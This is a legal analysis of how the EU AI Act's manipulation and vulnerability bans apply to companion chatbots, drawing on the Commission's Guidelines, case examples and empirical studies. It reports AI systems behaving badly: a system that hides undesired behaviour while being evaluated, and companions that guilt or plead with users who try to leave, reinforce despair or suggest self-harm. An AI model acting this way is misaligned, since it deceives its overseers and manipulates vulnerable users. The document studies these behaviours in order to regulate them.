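In paragraph 40 of the Guidelines, the European Commission expects providers not to release systems that are reasonably likely to behave, or be directly used, in a prohibited way. This includes general-purpose chatbots, which have no single intended use, even if the provider never offered them as companions or therapists. Providers should take "effective and verifiable measures" against reasonably foreseeable harmful behaviour and misuse, as far as is feasible and proportionate. For chatbots, the Commission lists safe and ethical design, technical safeguards, restrictions on use, transparency, user control and suitable instructions. Providers should also exclude prohibited uses in their contracts with deployers.

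Contract terms alone would do little for the man in his kitchen, who is not a deployer and has probably never read them. The word "verifiable" is more useful to him because it implies that a provider should be able to show what it tested before release and what it changed as a result. But tests can miss undesired behaviour. The Commission describes an AI system that learns to recognise when it is being evaluated, suspends such behaviour and resumes it afterwards. A provider aware of this possibility can hardly treat a passed test as proof that users are safe.

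Under paragraph 96 of the Commission's guidelines, providers are not responsible for harm that results from factors outside the system which they could neither control nor reasonably foresee, such as a user's depression caused by events in their private life. This exclusion protects a company less if it promotes its chatbot to unhappy people, because it can then foresee that some users will be depressed.

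### The word "purposefully"

The ban on "purposefully" manipulative techniques can apply even when no one had a purpose, which is awkward. Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026), in *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, trace this to vocabulary that lawmakers borrowed from psychology. They argue that saying a system "deploys" techniques "purposefully" makes a statistical process sound like a person with a strategy. They fear that enforcers will try to establish what the system intended instead of examining its outputs and who configured it. They would replace this language with "output-effect analysis".

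Lasser-Chere and colleagues are right that the language is misleading, but the consequences may be less serious than they fear. They acknowledge that the AI Act does not require the provider or deployer to have intended significant harm. An authority can also prove a distorting effect without proving an objective, and the duties and fines fall on providers and deployers, not on the software. In the Guidelines, the Commission writes that the AI system may be what deploys the techniques, "rather than the provider or the deployer". This could encourage the confusion, and a company might quote it to distance itself from its product. But under the same paragraph, it also matters whether the provider took precautions, which brings the assessment back to the people who built and released the system.

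Another solution is to keep the word "purposefully" and give it a wider meaning. Claire Boine's doctoral thesis at the University of Ottawa, *Unveiling Hidden Assumptions* (2025), argues that the AI Act is a product safety law and should prevent harm from products whatever their makers intended. Her definition of "purposeful" would cover any action directly attributable to the company in creating and deploying the system, including training, interface design and safety measures. If a company released a system that could acquire its own goals and deceive people, the deception would count as purposeful. She would exclude only outside interference, such as a cyberattack or an unauthorised modification.

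This reading is easier to apply than the Commission's, under which whether a technique is purposeful depends on the precautions around it. It also stops companies from benefiting from ignorance of their own models. However, it barely distinguishes careful providers from reckless ones, at least when deciding whether a technique was purposeful. A court may also hesitate to read "purposeful" so broadly. The Commission says in paragraph 57 that the bans in Article 5 should be interpreted narrowly, because violations interfere the most with other people's freedom and carry the AI Act's highest fines.

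### The average user and the individual user

People differ in how easily a chatbot can influence them, so authorities need a benchmark. The European Commission borrows one from the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices, which protects the average consumer, a person who is reasonably well informed, observant and cautious. In paragraph 81, the Commission adapts this to AI by considering the "average" individual within the group that a system targets. For a reminder tool sold to people with memory problems, the authority would consider how an average person with memory problems responds, rather than an average adult. Authorities judge the typical reaction with the help of behavioural research and other data, and nobody has to show that a certain percentage of users gave in.

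An authority may assess the effect on a specific individual if a test based on the average person is difficult or ineffective to apply. The Commission mentions highly personalised manipulation and harmful effects on specific vulnerable groups, and it justifies the exception by noting that the manipulation ban also refers to the behaviour of "a person". This exception could become the normal approach for companion AI. If a chatbot adapts its tone and suggestions to each user's history, the average user never sees the conversation that caused the harm. The authority would then ask whether the technique was capable of undermining this person's free choice, and whether it caused or was likely to cause significant harm. The conversation records would be the obvious evidence.

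Boine disputes the assumptions about human decision-making behind these rules. She notes that a leaked draft of the AI Act from April 2021 would have banned AI that manipulates people to their detriment through "choice architectures or other elements of user interfaces". The Commission's proposal later that month covered only subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerable groups. The Commission's staff explained that other EU laws on transparency, consent and unfair practices already guaranteed people's "free will and choice". Boine argues that this assumes adults are rational and decide well when given enough information, whereas people have cognitive biases, react to influences they do not notice, and often find reasons for a decision after they have made it. She concludes that a law that ignores this protects children and people with impaired cognition but leaves everyone else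 exposed.

The final AI Act and the Guidelines answer part of this criticism. The legislature added purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques to the ban, and the Commission recognises that such techniques exploit cognitive biases and can work on people who know about them. It also cites the Court of Justice's November 2024 judgment in *Compass Banca*, according to which cognitive biases may impair even an average consumer's decision-making. The Commission also interprets subliminal techniques more broadly than Boine feared. Paragraph 65 of the Guidelines includes influence whose existence, workings or effects a person is unaware of. This could cover more than images and sounds too brief or faint to notice, although most of the Commission's examples are of that kind.

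Her remaining objection is the extra burden of proof. An ordinary adult is still presumed to decide freely unless an authority can show that a technique impaired the decision. The Commission has doubts about this presumption in consumer law. Its October 2024 review, which Boine quotes, found a growing gap between the consumer behaviour presumed in law and what people experience online, and concluded that the rules on average and vulnerable consumers may need clarification or amendment.

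Boine proposes a different ban, on AI systems that use techniques or information beyond a person's knowledge, if these are likely to cause a decision that the person would not otherwise have made and that serves the interest of an operator of the system. It would not require proof of harm, because she regards manipulation as a harm in itself. The ban would clearly catch the reminder that uses its user's evening tiredness to sell him supplements. It would also catch much personalised advertising, which Recital 29 says is not harmful manipulation in itself when it is common and legitimate. It might miss the device that nags, because that device makes its requests openly. As a rule for everyone, the proposal has the advantage of making the operator's gain relevant, but replacing the vulnerability ban with it would leave the man with dementia worse off.

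### Mirroring and disclosure

Boine's examples mostly involve hidden knowledge about the user, whereas Krook's *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) is concerned with influence that happens openly. Chatbots tend to mirror a user's words, mood and reasoning. Between people, mirroring signals empathy and builds trust. A chatbot can build unearned trust in the same way, and companies have a commercial reason to allow this, because users who feel understood stay longer. The chatbot may also reinforce a user's despair over weeks or months, through conversations that each seem insignificant.

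Krook's main case is a Belgian man who died by suicide after six weeks of intensive conversations with a chatbot called Eliza, as the newspaper *La Libre* reported in March 2023. He was very anxious about the climate, and according to the newspaper, the chatbot systematically reinforced his dark mood and reasoning. His widow believes he would still be alive without it. The AI Act did not exist at the time, but Krook asks whether its manipulation ban would have applied. On one reading it would, since the harm was grave and had built up through manipulative conversations, but Krook doubts that an authority could prove a violation. The company intended to make an engaging product, not to cause a death, and because the man was already ill, it would be difficult to attribute his death to the chatbot alone.

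The doubt about intention is now much weaker. Krook relied on the European Parliament's 2023 draft for the recital on intention, and wrote as though the ban required the objective of distorting behaviour. The adopted Article 5 also covers systems that have that effect, and the European Commission has since confirmed that a provider need not have intended the manipulation. Causation remains difficult, but the bans require a plausible causal link, and the Guidelines do not require the chatbot to be the only cause. A user's existing illness could help the authority's case if the provider could foresee that people in distress would use the product and that mirroring would make them worse.

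It is harder to say whether mirroring is a manipulative technique at all. Therapists also reflect back what their patients say, and a chatbot that never did so would be unpleasant to talk to. The answer probably depends on how the system uses the trust it gains and whether the provider intervenes when a user's mood darkens. Chai Research, the company behind Eliza, added a message directing users to support services after it heard of the man's death. But when *La Libre* tried the chatbot, the chatbot still recommended forms of self-harm before the message appeared. A provider would struggle to argue that this is an effective safeguard under paragraph 40 of the Guidelines.

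Krook is also sceptical of the duty to tell users that they are talking to an AI. People became emotionally involved with the original Eliza, a simple program from the 1960s, although they knew it was a machine. More recently, participants in an experiment smiled and laughed when a robot patted them, and were more easily persuaded by it afterwards. Krook compares this to a magic show, where the audience knows about the trick and falls for it anyway. Labels may even backfire, since users in a study funded by Meta trusted an application more when it was labelled as using AI.

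The evidence for this last claim is mixed. Krook cites other studies in which people trusted advice less once they knew an algorithm had produced it. His suggestion that labels might increase trust in therapy chatbots even more is speculative, because the research he cites on Replika, a companion chatbot, shows only that users became attached despite knowing what it was. More trust is also not necessarily a problem if the system is trustworthy.

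His more modest claim, that a label does not prevent attachment or manipulation, is well supported, and the European Commission largely agrees. It says disclosure reduces the risk of deception, but acknowledges in a footnote that chatbots may still distort people's behaviour when they carry such notices. The manipulation ban can then apply if its other conditions are met. A label can correct the belief that a companion is human, but it does not help users who already know they are talking to an AI and still cannot bring themselves to end the conversation.

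## How much harm the bans require, and how it is shown

The vulnerability and manipulation bans both require significant harm, so an AI companion can exploit a user's age and change how she behaves but still fall outside the vulnerability ban. The AI Act does not define "significant harm", but Recital 29 refers to "sufficiently important adverse impacts" on health or financial interests and includes harm that accumulates over time. Most of the detail comes from the European Commission's Guidelines, which give the term the same meaning under both bans.

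### Four kinds of harm

The European Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm in paragraphs 86 to 90. Physical harm includes injury, illness and damage to property. Psychological harm means adverse effects on mental health and emotional well-being, which may build up unnoticed and are hard to measure. The Commission discusses financial and economic harm together, with financial loss, financial exclusion and economic instability as examples. One kind of harm often leads to another. For instance, addictive design may make a user anxious, and the anxiety may disrupt her sleep and eventually damage her health.

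Psychological harm can be enough on its own, since the AI Act does not require physical harm. BEUC warns that the harm threshold often excludes psychological harm, and wants the Act to recognise the damage that dependency does even without physical harm. The warning is understandable, because the Commission's example of a harmful companion app ends in suicidal behaviour and danger to other people. A provider could cite that example to argue that anxiety or withdrawal is not serious enough. The Commission's examples about children are a good answer to that argument, since they include increased anxiety and dependency among the psychological harms.

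### One user and five factors

Paragraph 92 of the Guidelines lists five factors for judging whether harm is significant: its severity, its context and cumulative effects, its scale and intensity, the vulnerability of the people affected, and its duration and reversibility. The European Commission derived them by analogy from other EU law, citing two judgments about damage to protected natural sites. It does not say how much weight each factor has.

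Suppose a 79-year-old widow has used a voice companion for eight months. She has spent 3,000 euros on its paid features, mostly long calls at 12 euros each, and no longer goes to the day centre she used to attend two days a week. The companion offers the calls when she mentions feeling alone, often on the mornings when the centre's bus comes. Assume that these offers exploit a vulnerability due to her age and have materially distorted her behaviour, so that only the harm is in dispute.

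The severity of the harm depends on effects that an outsider can observe. She spends 375 euros a month, more than a quarter of her pension of 1,400 euros, and has started to put off dental treatment. The same spending would do a rich woman less harm. Her absences from the day centre mean that she misses company, a hot meal and some exercise, and that its staff are less likely to notice if she is unwell. The Commission tells authorities to consider such harms in combination, which makes her case more serious than the spending or the absences would be alone.

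An authority may consider the cumulative effect of her 250 payments of 12 euros, about one a day, even though no single payment would cause concern. The context also includes her existing state. The provider will say that she was lonely before she had the companion, but someone with few contacts loses more by giving up two days of company a week than someone with a large family nearby.

Her case is weakest on scale, because the Commission considers whether the harm affects many people and she is only one, though the provider's records might reveal hundreds like her. Harming many people slightly isn't enough, since paragraph 91 requires the effects on individuals to be material and significant in every case. A company that overcharged 200,000 older users by five euros a month would take a million euros a month from them, perhaps without significantly harming anyone. Intensity counts in her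 favour if she talks to the companion for five hours a day.

Harm that is less significant for people in general may be significant for older people. A 79-year-old woman's age therefore counts twice, once to bring her within the ban and again when the authority weighs the harm. This is fair to the provider as long as the authority gives a separate reason each time. At her age she cannot earn back money she has lost, and months of sitting indoors may take away strength that a woman of 40 would soon regain.

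Long-lasting or irreversible harm typically meets the threshold, while brief and reversible effects may not, unless they occur often. A refund would restore the widow's savings but not her strength or her teeth, and the centre may have given her place to someone else.

The harm to her is probably significant, mainly because the financial strain and the isolation have gone on together for months. It probably would not be if she could easily afford the calls and had left the centre because she disliked it. Many real cases would fall between these two, and the authority has wide discretion in deciding them. The Future of Privacy Forum considers the threshold for meeting all the bans' conditions high and some of its elements highly subjective. *Significant Harm in EU Law*, a workshop abstract on voice assistants, also warns that the lack of a definition increases legal uncertainty.

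### Harm that has not happened yet

An authority can act before the eighth month, because reasonably likely harm is enough. The Guidelines set no percentage for "reasonably likely". Suppose 2 per cent of a companion's 50,000 older users would be harmed as the widow was. Harm to any particular user is unlikely, but harm to about a thousand people is almost certain. That is probably enough to make the harm reasonably likely, since the European Commission's example of the well-being chatbot requires foreseeable harm only to "certain users".

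Under paragraph 94, an authority should assess whether the provider could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it took appropriate measures to prevent it. The standard is objective and draws on technical and scientific knowledge, so failing to investigate a risk does not excuse a provider. Krook argues that cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm are now so well known that further cases are foreseeable. Companies' own statements can also make harm foreseeable. Teo and colleagues quote OpenAI's acknowledgement that its safeguards can be less reliable in long conversations. A company that sells long calls to lonely people would then find it hard to claim that it could not have foreseen a failure late in a call.

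In paragraph 95, the Commission also expects chatbot providers to comply with other laws and industry standards as a safeguard. The widow's provider could have set a monthly spending limit and stopped the companion from selling calls when she said she was lonely. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #24* (2025) notes that providers of general-purpose systems may not see how deployers use them, which makes prevention harder. That difficulty doesn't apply to a spending limit, which the provider would set on its own payment page.

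Once serious harm has occurred, it is less clear how much a provider's good precautions help. Article 5 applies to a system that "causes" significant harm and contains no exception for careful providers. The Commission considers precautions when it explains "reasonably likely", a phrase that suits predictions better than harm that has already happened. A court might decide that, after such harm, precautions affect only the size of the fine.

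A provider may also blame an outside cause. Suppose the widow stopped going to the day centre because her best friend there had died. The companion did not cause that, but the Commission's example in paragraph 96 concerns events that are "not known" and lie beyond the user's interactions with the system. A companion that remembers conversations may have a record of the death. If she told it about her friend and it responded by selling her longer calls, it exploited grief that had an outside cause.

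### Why slow psychological harm is hard to attribute

An authority has to connect the exploitation to the change in behaviour, and the change in behaviour to the harm. The Guidelines do not list this causal link as a separate condition of the bans, but the Future of Privacy Forum reasonably treats it as one. The connection between behaviour and harm is obvious for the widow's 3,000 euros, because each payment is a loss. If the harm is psychological, an authority needs evidence of both connections.

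Lonely people are more likely to want an AI companion, so if heavy users are lonelier than other people, the companion may have isolated them, they may have been isolated already, or both. Usually nobody measured their mood before they started using it. Loneliness and depression also ease or worsen without any chatbot, so even a clear decline in the widow's mood over eight months does not show how she would have felt without the product.

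The harm may also come from many messages together rather than any single one. Telling her once that she need not go out in the rain is kind, but a companion that says so every week may help to keep her at home. Teo and colleagues add that users' feedback trains chatbots to sound caring, which makes it harder to attribute the result to the developer alone. This should matter less legally, because the provider chose to train its system on that feedback.

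Krook notes that no criminal or civil case followed the death of the Belgian man who had confided in the chatbot Eliza, and thinks this could mean there was not enough evidence that the chatbot caused his death. That inference is weak, since families have many reasons not to sue. Harm can sometimes be attributed to a system even when the person was already ill. Krook also cites a British coroner's finding that social media recommendation systems had contributed to a teenager's death.

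A plausible causal link is enough, and the European Commission counts worsened mental health as harm in two of its examples. An authority therefore only has to show that the companion plausibly made the widow lonelier, even if she was already lonely. It still needs a comparison, such as her own earlier life or similar people who did not use the product.

### A narrow reading or a cautious one

The European Commission favours a narrow interpretation in paragraph 57 of the Guidelines, but in paragraph 115 it calls for a precautionary approach to children, older people, disabled people and socio-economically disadvantaged people where there is uncertainty and potential for significant harm.

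The best argument for a narrow reading is the penalty. A company that breaches Article 5 may have to pay up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so it should be able to tell beforehand what the law forbids. A ban also takes the product away from people it helps. And if uncertainty about harm were enough for a ban, an authority could prohibit almost any new companion, because nobody can prove that a product launched this year will be harmless after five years of use. The Commission's other reason, that violations interfere the most with other people's freedom, is less convincing and, if anything, supports a broad reading.

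The case for caution is that some psychological harm develops slowly and is difficult to reverse, so vulnerable users would be exposed to it while authorities waited for conclusive studies. In paragraph 93, the Commission refers to the EU's aim of a high level of protection and to Article 191(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which contains the precautionary principle for environmental policy. In one of the judgments it cites, on cockle fishing in the Wadden Sea, the Court of Justice held that authorities may permit such an activity only if no reasonable scientific doubt remains that it will not harm the protected site.

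The analogy is limited because the fishermen needed a permit, whereas the provider of a companion AI needs no permission under Article 5. The authority has to establish a breach. The judgment supports taking uncertain risks seriously, but it does not justify making every provider prove that its product is safe.

The two paragraphs fit together best if paragraph 57 applies to the meaning of Article 5 and paragraph 115 to uncertainty about the facts. An authority would then not interpret "disability" to include a few weeks of sadness, but it could act on incomplete evidence that a product seriously harms people with dementia. The Commission itself will need a solution like this because, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Guidelines bind it in how it applies the law, unless it can justify a departure.

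Many cases do not depend on this choice. A chatbot that urges a child to injure himself, for example, is likely to breach the bans on either reading. The choice matters for products that affect vulnerable people slowly and have not been in use for long. After three months, the widow has spent 1,125 euros and missed a few days at the centre. On a narrow reading, she has not yet suffered significant harm, and any forecast is speculative. On a cautious reading, the authority could act if other users with the same pattern had gone on to suffer serious harm. The choice would also decide the case of a new dementia companion that nobody has studied over several years. The cautious reading would not help a healthy man of 45 with a secure income, because paragraph 115 does not apply to him.

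Teo and colleagues cite research in which AI companions relieved loneliness, so an authority that withdraws one may harm some of the people it wants to protect. It should weigh that risk too and, where possible, order a change to the harmful feature before it removes the product.

### Whether the threshold is too high

Consumer law has no threshold of significant harm, as the European Commission acknowledges in paragraph 136. An unfair practice need only be likely to make the average consumer take a purchasing decision she would not otherwise have taken, so one misleading offer of a 12-euro call could be unlawful. Under product safety law, authorities can address risks to physical and mental health that fall short of significant harm. Data protection law's rules on automated decisions also use a broader concept, "significant effect". The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of profiling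 for political targeting, which could affect citizens significantly without significantly harming them.

Critics argue the higher threshold defeats the purpose of the bans. The Commission says the bans protect autonomy and dignity and should prevent AI systems from reducing people to tools. A woman whom an AI companion manipulates into a small purchase has been used as a tool, even if she can afford it. BEUC objects that the threshold indirectly allows manipulation up to a certain point. A provider could adjust its product to stay just below that point by taking only a little from each user.

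The opposing argument is that useful care products would become illegal without the threshold. In paragraph 134, the Commission describes a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. Although the chatbot uses a listed technique and changes behaviour, the Commission considers it lawful because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. A robot that gets a man with dementia to drink enough water may also rely on influences he does not notice. Recital 29 protects lawful medical treatment under certain conditions, but much daily care is not medical treatment.

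This is a good argument for requiring harm, but not for requiring that it be significant. If authorities weigh benefits against discomfort, the chatbot for smokers causes no harm overall and would remain lawful under a lower threshold. The case for "significant" is instead that the EU should keep its heaviest AI fines for serious cases and let other laws deal with the rest. That argument depends on how well the other laws work. BEUC doubts that the directive on unfair commercial practices covers the design features through which AI companions influence people. If it is right, much moderate harm has no effective remedy.

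### Evidence an authority could use

The provider holds much of the evidence. Its usage logs could show how long the widow talked each day, what she said before each offer and how often she refused. The logs are good evidence of what the companion did and how her behaviour changed, but weak evidence of her health. They also contain intimate conversations, so an authority should take only what it needs.

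Internal metrics can show what the company knew and what it rewarded. If staff had a target for minutes of use, or a chart of spending by age group, the company would struggle to argue that the widow's spending was unforeseeable. Many online companies also run A/B tests, in which they give a new feature to a random group of users and compare them with users who don't have it. Because the groups are random, such a test is strong evidence of whether the feature changes behaviour. If offering calls after sad remarks doubled sales among users over 75, the link between the technique and the spending would be hard to deny. However, these tests usually measure clicks, time and money rather than well-being.

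Controlled trials can fill that gap. Researchers randomly assign people to use a companion or not, and measure their loneliness or depression before and after. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, which they might not be if people chose for themselves, since lonely people choose companions. But a trial of a few weeks can miss harm that takes eight months to appear. The average result may also look harmless if most participants feel slightly better and a few become much worse. Trials may also leave out people with dementia or severe depression, whom the authority most needs to know about. These limits are another reason for long-term studies, which Teo and colleagues want along with more transparency from the platforms.

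Incident reports come from users, relatives, carers and doctors, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to an authority. Reports are often the earliest sign of a problem. They also put the provider on notice, since a company that has received many complaints about the same feature can foresee more. They cannot be used to work out how common the harm is, because nobody knows how many users had no problem or never reported one.

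An authority or consumer group can also test a product from outside. For BEUC's report, testers posed as three invented users with different vulnerabilities and held conversations of about half an hour over six weeks. Such tests can expose weak safeguards, as when Snapchat's My AI refused an underage sign-up but then accepted the same email address with a different age. The testers acknowledge that chatbots change quickly, that the same test may give different results and that they could not see the systems' inner workings. Each invented user also tried only one product, so the results do not support a fair comparison. Because the users are invented, this method can show risky behaviour by a chatbot but not a resulting harm such as depression.

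A provider may respond that its system is too complex for anyone to say why it made a particular offer. The European Commission says in paragraph 94 that a system's opacity or transparency may affect the conclusion about causation, but does not say in which direction. Opacity should not protect the provider, since that would reward companies for understanding their products less. An authority could infer a causal link from a consistent pattern unless the provider gives a better explanation.

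In the widow's case, some of the most useful records would come from outside the companion's logs. The day centre keeps an attendance register, her bank has a list of payments, and her doctor may have noted her weight and mood before she bought the companion. If she began missing the day centre the week the companion started selling morning calls, the provider would need to explain the timing. If her friend died that same week, the authority would need the logs to see how the companion responded to the news.

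## When a product is designed to create attachment

The 79-year-old widow paid for her companion by the call, so part of the harm showed up on her bank statements. Many companion apps charge a flat subscription or nothing, and their makers work mainly to make users fond of the apps. Article 5 does not forbid this as such. Distinguishing attachment from affection, engagement and dependency helps show when the bans might still apply.

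*Designed attachment* is an emotional bond with an AI system that its design features are meant to produce. People can also grow fond of products that weren't designed for this, such as old cars and robot vacuum cleaners. Engagement is activity that a company can measure from its logs, such as minutes, messages and payments. A man who spends three hours a day using a chatbot to translate a novel is highly engaged but may not be attached. *Emotional dependency* is reliance on an AI system for emotional support that the person finds hard to reduce and that harms them or displaces other relationships. A woman who says goodnight to her AI companion and would miss it, but sees her sister as often as before, is attached but not dependent.

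Researchers use these words more loosely. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) measures emotional dependence by how distressed people feel when separated from a chatbot and how much they think they need it. A high score is a warning sign, but it does not establish the harm that the bans require, because someone could score high on both measures and still have a full social life.

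### How the features work

*Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) inventories the features of five popular companion apps: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. In each app, a researcher followed a script that covered signing up, using the free features, paying for a subscription and cancelling. Other team members then marked instances of human-like design and "dark patterns" in recordings of these sessions. They defined dark patterns as interfaces that benefit the designer at the user's expense, whether or not the designer intended this. The AI Accountability Lab's *AI Companions* (2026), a policy brief by members of the same team, reports totals of 276 dark patterns and 171 instances of human-like design.

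Memory makes separate conversations feel like one relationship. SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC describe how a companion that recalls birthdays, routines and private jokes simulates the continuity of a friendship. Memory also makes a companion harder to leave, because a new one would know nothing about the user. Paradot tells users that it is forming memories of them, and when they click to see those memories, it shows them an offer to upgrade.

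The user sets the companion's personality or mood, and the model builds rapport by reflecting the user's feelings back. A human-like persona adds a name, a face, a voice and sometimes a human typing rhythm, which all encourage people to assume there is a mind behind the words. Over a third of the human-like elements that Rauh and colleagues found implied inner states such as emotions or desires. About a quarter presented the character as able to act in the physical world, for example by suggesting that it and the user go out for coffee. Replika has a diary of what the character "did" while the user was away.

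Constant availability matters because people become attached to a partner they perceive as safe and reliable, according to attachment theory as summarised in *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025). Unlike a friend, an AI companion always answers at three in the morning, and the user need not worry about annoying it. This availability can also cause users to lose sleep.

When the companion starts the conversation, a user who was not thinking about it has to decide whether to respond. All five apps encouraged regular visits through daily rewards, notifications or characters that expressed worry about the user's absence. Linky sent dozens of messages a day, and users had to go through at least four settings on two screens to turn them off.

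Finally, some characters express hurt or need when the user wants to leave. Rauh and colleagues told each character they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's begged them not to go and said it would miss them deeply. Replika's asked what was making them want to cancel. HiWaifu's tried to make them feel a little guilty, then walked away. Such replies work by making an ordinary goodbye seem to hurt someone.

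The other features, such as memory and availability at night, are obviously useful to the user. It is less clear how users benefit from a companion that pleads, or from the levels that Linky, Paradot and Replika use to score the user's "relationship" with a character. These levels unlock more features as the score rises.

Rauh and colleagues recorded what a new user sees over a short period and did not test how the features affect people. The replies they recorded to a threat to leave are single messages. They also found it hard to distinguish marketing from manipulation. Annotators disagreed roughly twice as often as usual over patterns that did not fit existing categories, such as a character thanking the user for a purchase.

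### Three companions in the Guidelines

The European Commission discusses three systems of this kind in the Guidelines.

| Example | Design | Effect on users | Legal significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 88 | Imitates human speech, behaviour and emotions, and uses emotional cues to influence feelings and opinions | Emotional dependency and addiction-like behaviour, possibly leading to suicidal behaviour or danger to others | Illustrates psychological harm under the manipulation ban |
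| Paragraph 116, third example | Human-like, with simulated emotional responses to children | Unhealthy attachment, a distorted idea of human relationships, anxiety and dependency | Illustrates significant harm under the vulnerability ban |
| Paragraph 134, first example | Human-like, with affective computing (technology that detects or simulates emotions) to make it more appealing | More engagement, but no serious harm, unhealthy attachment or dependency is reasonably likely | Outside both bans |

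The design column alone is not enough to tell which product is lawful, because all three systems are human-like and work on the user's emotions. They differ mainly in whether they are likely to harm the people who use them. But the European Commission adds, in paragraph 134, that the lawful companion engages in no "other" manipulative or deceptive practices that are likely to cause such harm. This leaves open whether the emotional design is itself a manipulative practice that happens to be harmless.

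At the end of paragraph 116, the Commission tries to distinguish products by their design. It contrasts "deliberate addictive and exploitative design features" with the legitimate pursuit of engagement. But it describes legitimate engagement as respecting autonomy and children's safety and not leading to significant harm, so the test still depends on harm.

To know whether its product is lawful, a provider therefore has to study its users as well as check the product's features before launch. The same software might be lawful when healthy adults use it and prohibited when its provider sells it to people with dementia. It might also become harder to defend after a year, once the provider knows from its own data that many users have stopped seeing their friends. Design still matters, because each ban requires a technique or an act of exploitation as well as harm.

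The evidence for the first example is weaker than its wording suggests. The Commission cites only one study for it, a taxonomy of harmful companion behaviour by Renwen Zhang and colleagues. According to *CoMPASS* (2026), a paper on how language models reinforce one-sided relationships, the taxonomy sorts 35,390 excerpts of Replika conversations into six categories, which include harassment, self-harm and privacy violations but not dependency. The taxonomy supports the claim that companions can behave harmfully, but an authority would need other research to show that a design makes people dependent.

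### Similar features, different conduct

The tests by SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC show how differently products with similar features can behave. Replika talked to "Mark", a fictional man looking for a girlfriend-like experience. Although the app was set to "friend", the character turned romantic without an explicit request, proposed dates and made up shared stories. When Mark said that he sometimes wanted to beat women, the character validated his feelings. The app offered its paid version more often when the conversation was emotionally or sexually intense. But it sent helpline numbers when Mark mentioned suicide.

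On Character.AI, "Maya" confided in a character that presented itself as a therapist. It assured her their conversations would stay confidential and offered itself as adequate support, even after she described serious danger. When she stopped writing, the company sent reminder emails. Snapchat's My AI, tested with an invented minor called "Anna", refused to flirt and referred her to trusted adults and crisis services, though it sometimes broke off abruptly when she was distressed.

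Each product was tested with only one persona, so the tests cannot be used to rank the three apps. My AI, for example, may have been more careful because Anna was a minor. But an authority that relied on a list of features would still have missed most of what worried the testers. It would have to read conversations, including long ones, because Replika became less cautious about violence as the weeks went on.

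### Experiments on saying goodbye

The clearest experimental evidence is on apps that plead with users to stay when they say goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Between 11 and 23 per cent of conversations in three datasets contained a farewell, and in long conversations the share could exceed half. A goodbye is a sign that the user is about to leave, and the app can respond before they do.

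The researchers then had a language model play the user in six apps. In each app, it held 200 conversations, exchanging four pairs of messages with the companion and then saying goodbye. Two of the researchers coded the replies. PolyBuzz replied manipulatively to 59 per cent of the goodbyes, Talkie to 57, Replika to 31, Character.AI to 26.5 and Chai to 13.5, an average of 37.4 per cent across the five. The sixth app, Flourish, which its maker designed for well-being, never did so. Its result makes it difficult for other providers to call such replies an unavoidable side effect of the technology.

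De Freitas and colleagues asked 1,161 American adults to chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave a randomly chosen reply, and participants could leave or continue. On average, they stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages after a neutral goodbye. When the companion said it wanted to tell them one more thing, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Replies that used guilt, pressure or a pretended grab of the arm kept people 26 to 47 seconds longer than the neutral reply did.

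Curiosity explained the difference in the "one more thing" group, and anger explained some of the extra messages in all the groups. Enjoyment did not explain the difference. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative reply. In three quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, often politely, as if they might offend the chatbot. Another experiment with 1,160 people found that the "one more thing" reply worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it works without an existing bond.

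For the bans, this experiment is good evidence that a design feature can get people to act against an intention they have just stated, but poor evidence of harm, because the participants had no prior relationship with the companion and lost about a minute. It did not test the effect on someone who loves the companion and hears such a plea every night for a year.

### Trials that lasted longer

In the four-week trial run jointly by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Fang and colleagues randomly assigned 981 adults to one of nine conditions. Each condition paired text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice with personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. Participants had to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. OpenAI's account of the trial, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), adds that participants received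 100 dollars for completing it.

People who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier, more emotionally dependent and less sociable at the end of the trial, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But the researchers did not randomise how long people talked, so these problems may have led to heavy use rather than resulted from it. Loneliness dropped slightly across the whole group. The trial had no comparison group that used no chatbot, so the drop could have been due to the season rather than ChatGPT.

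In the randomised comparisons, at equal usage, people with the engaging voice were less dependent than those who typed, and people who discussed personal topics were less dependent than those who chose their own topics. The advantage of voice faded among heavy users. So an expressive design does not automatically produce dependency. But the engaging voice also led people to talk longer, about six minutes a day compared with four for text, so a comparison at equal usage may hide part of its effect.

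In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomised the feature that matters most here, how strongly an AI encourages a relationship with its user. They adjusted a language model's internal activations to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday over four weeks. For comparison, a second trial gave another 1,506 people a single conversation.

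The relationship-seeking versions increased attachment. On 100-point scales, they raised people's sadness at the end of conversations by 6 points and their feeling of being understood by 10. People found them 11 points more engaging than the cold versions in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Kirk and colleagues interpret this pattern as a split between "liking" and "wanting", which also occurs in addictions, where people want to continue with something they enjoy less and less. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychosocial health.

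Attachment peaked with moderately warm models, so a provider can't defend its companion by pointing out that others are warmer. Giving the model access to earlier conversations did not make it more likeable or engaging, although memory is one of the features companion apps advertise most.

This is the best evidence so far that design itself can create attachment, but it doesn't show dependency. A few extra points on a sadness scale are far from significant harm, and the participants were a cross-section of the public who talked to the model for a few minutes a day.

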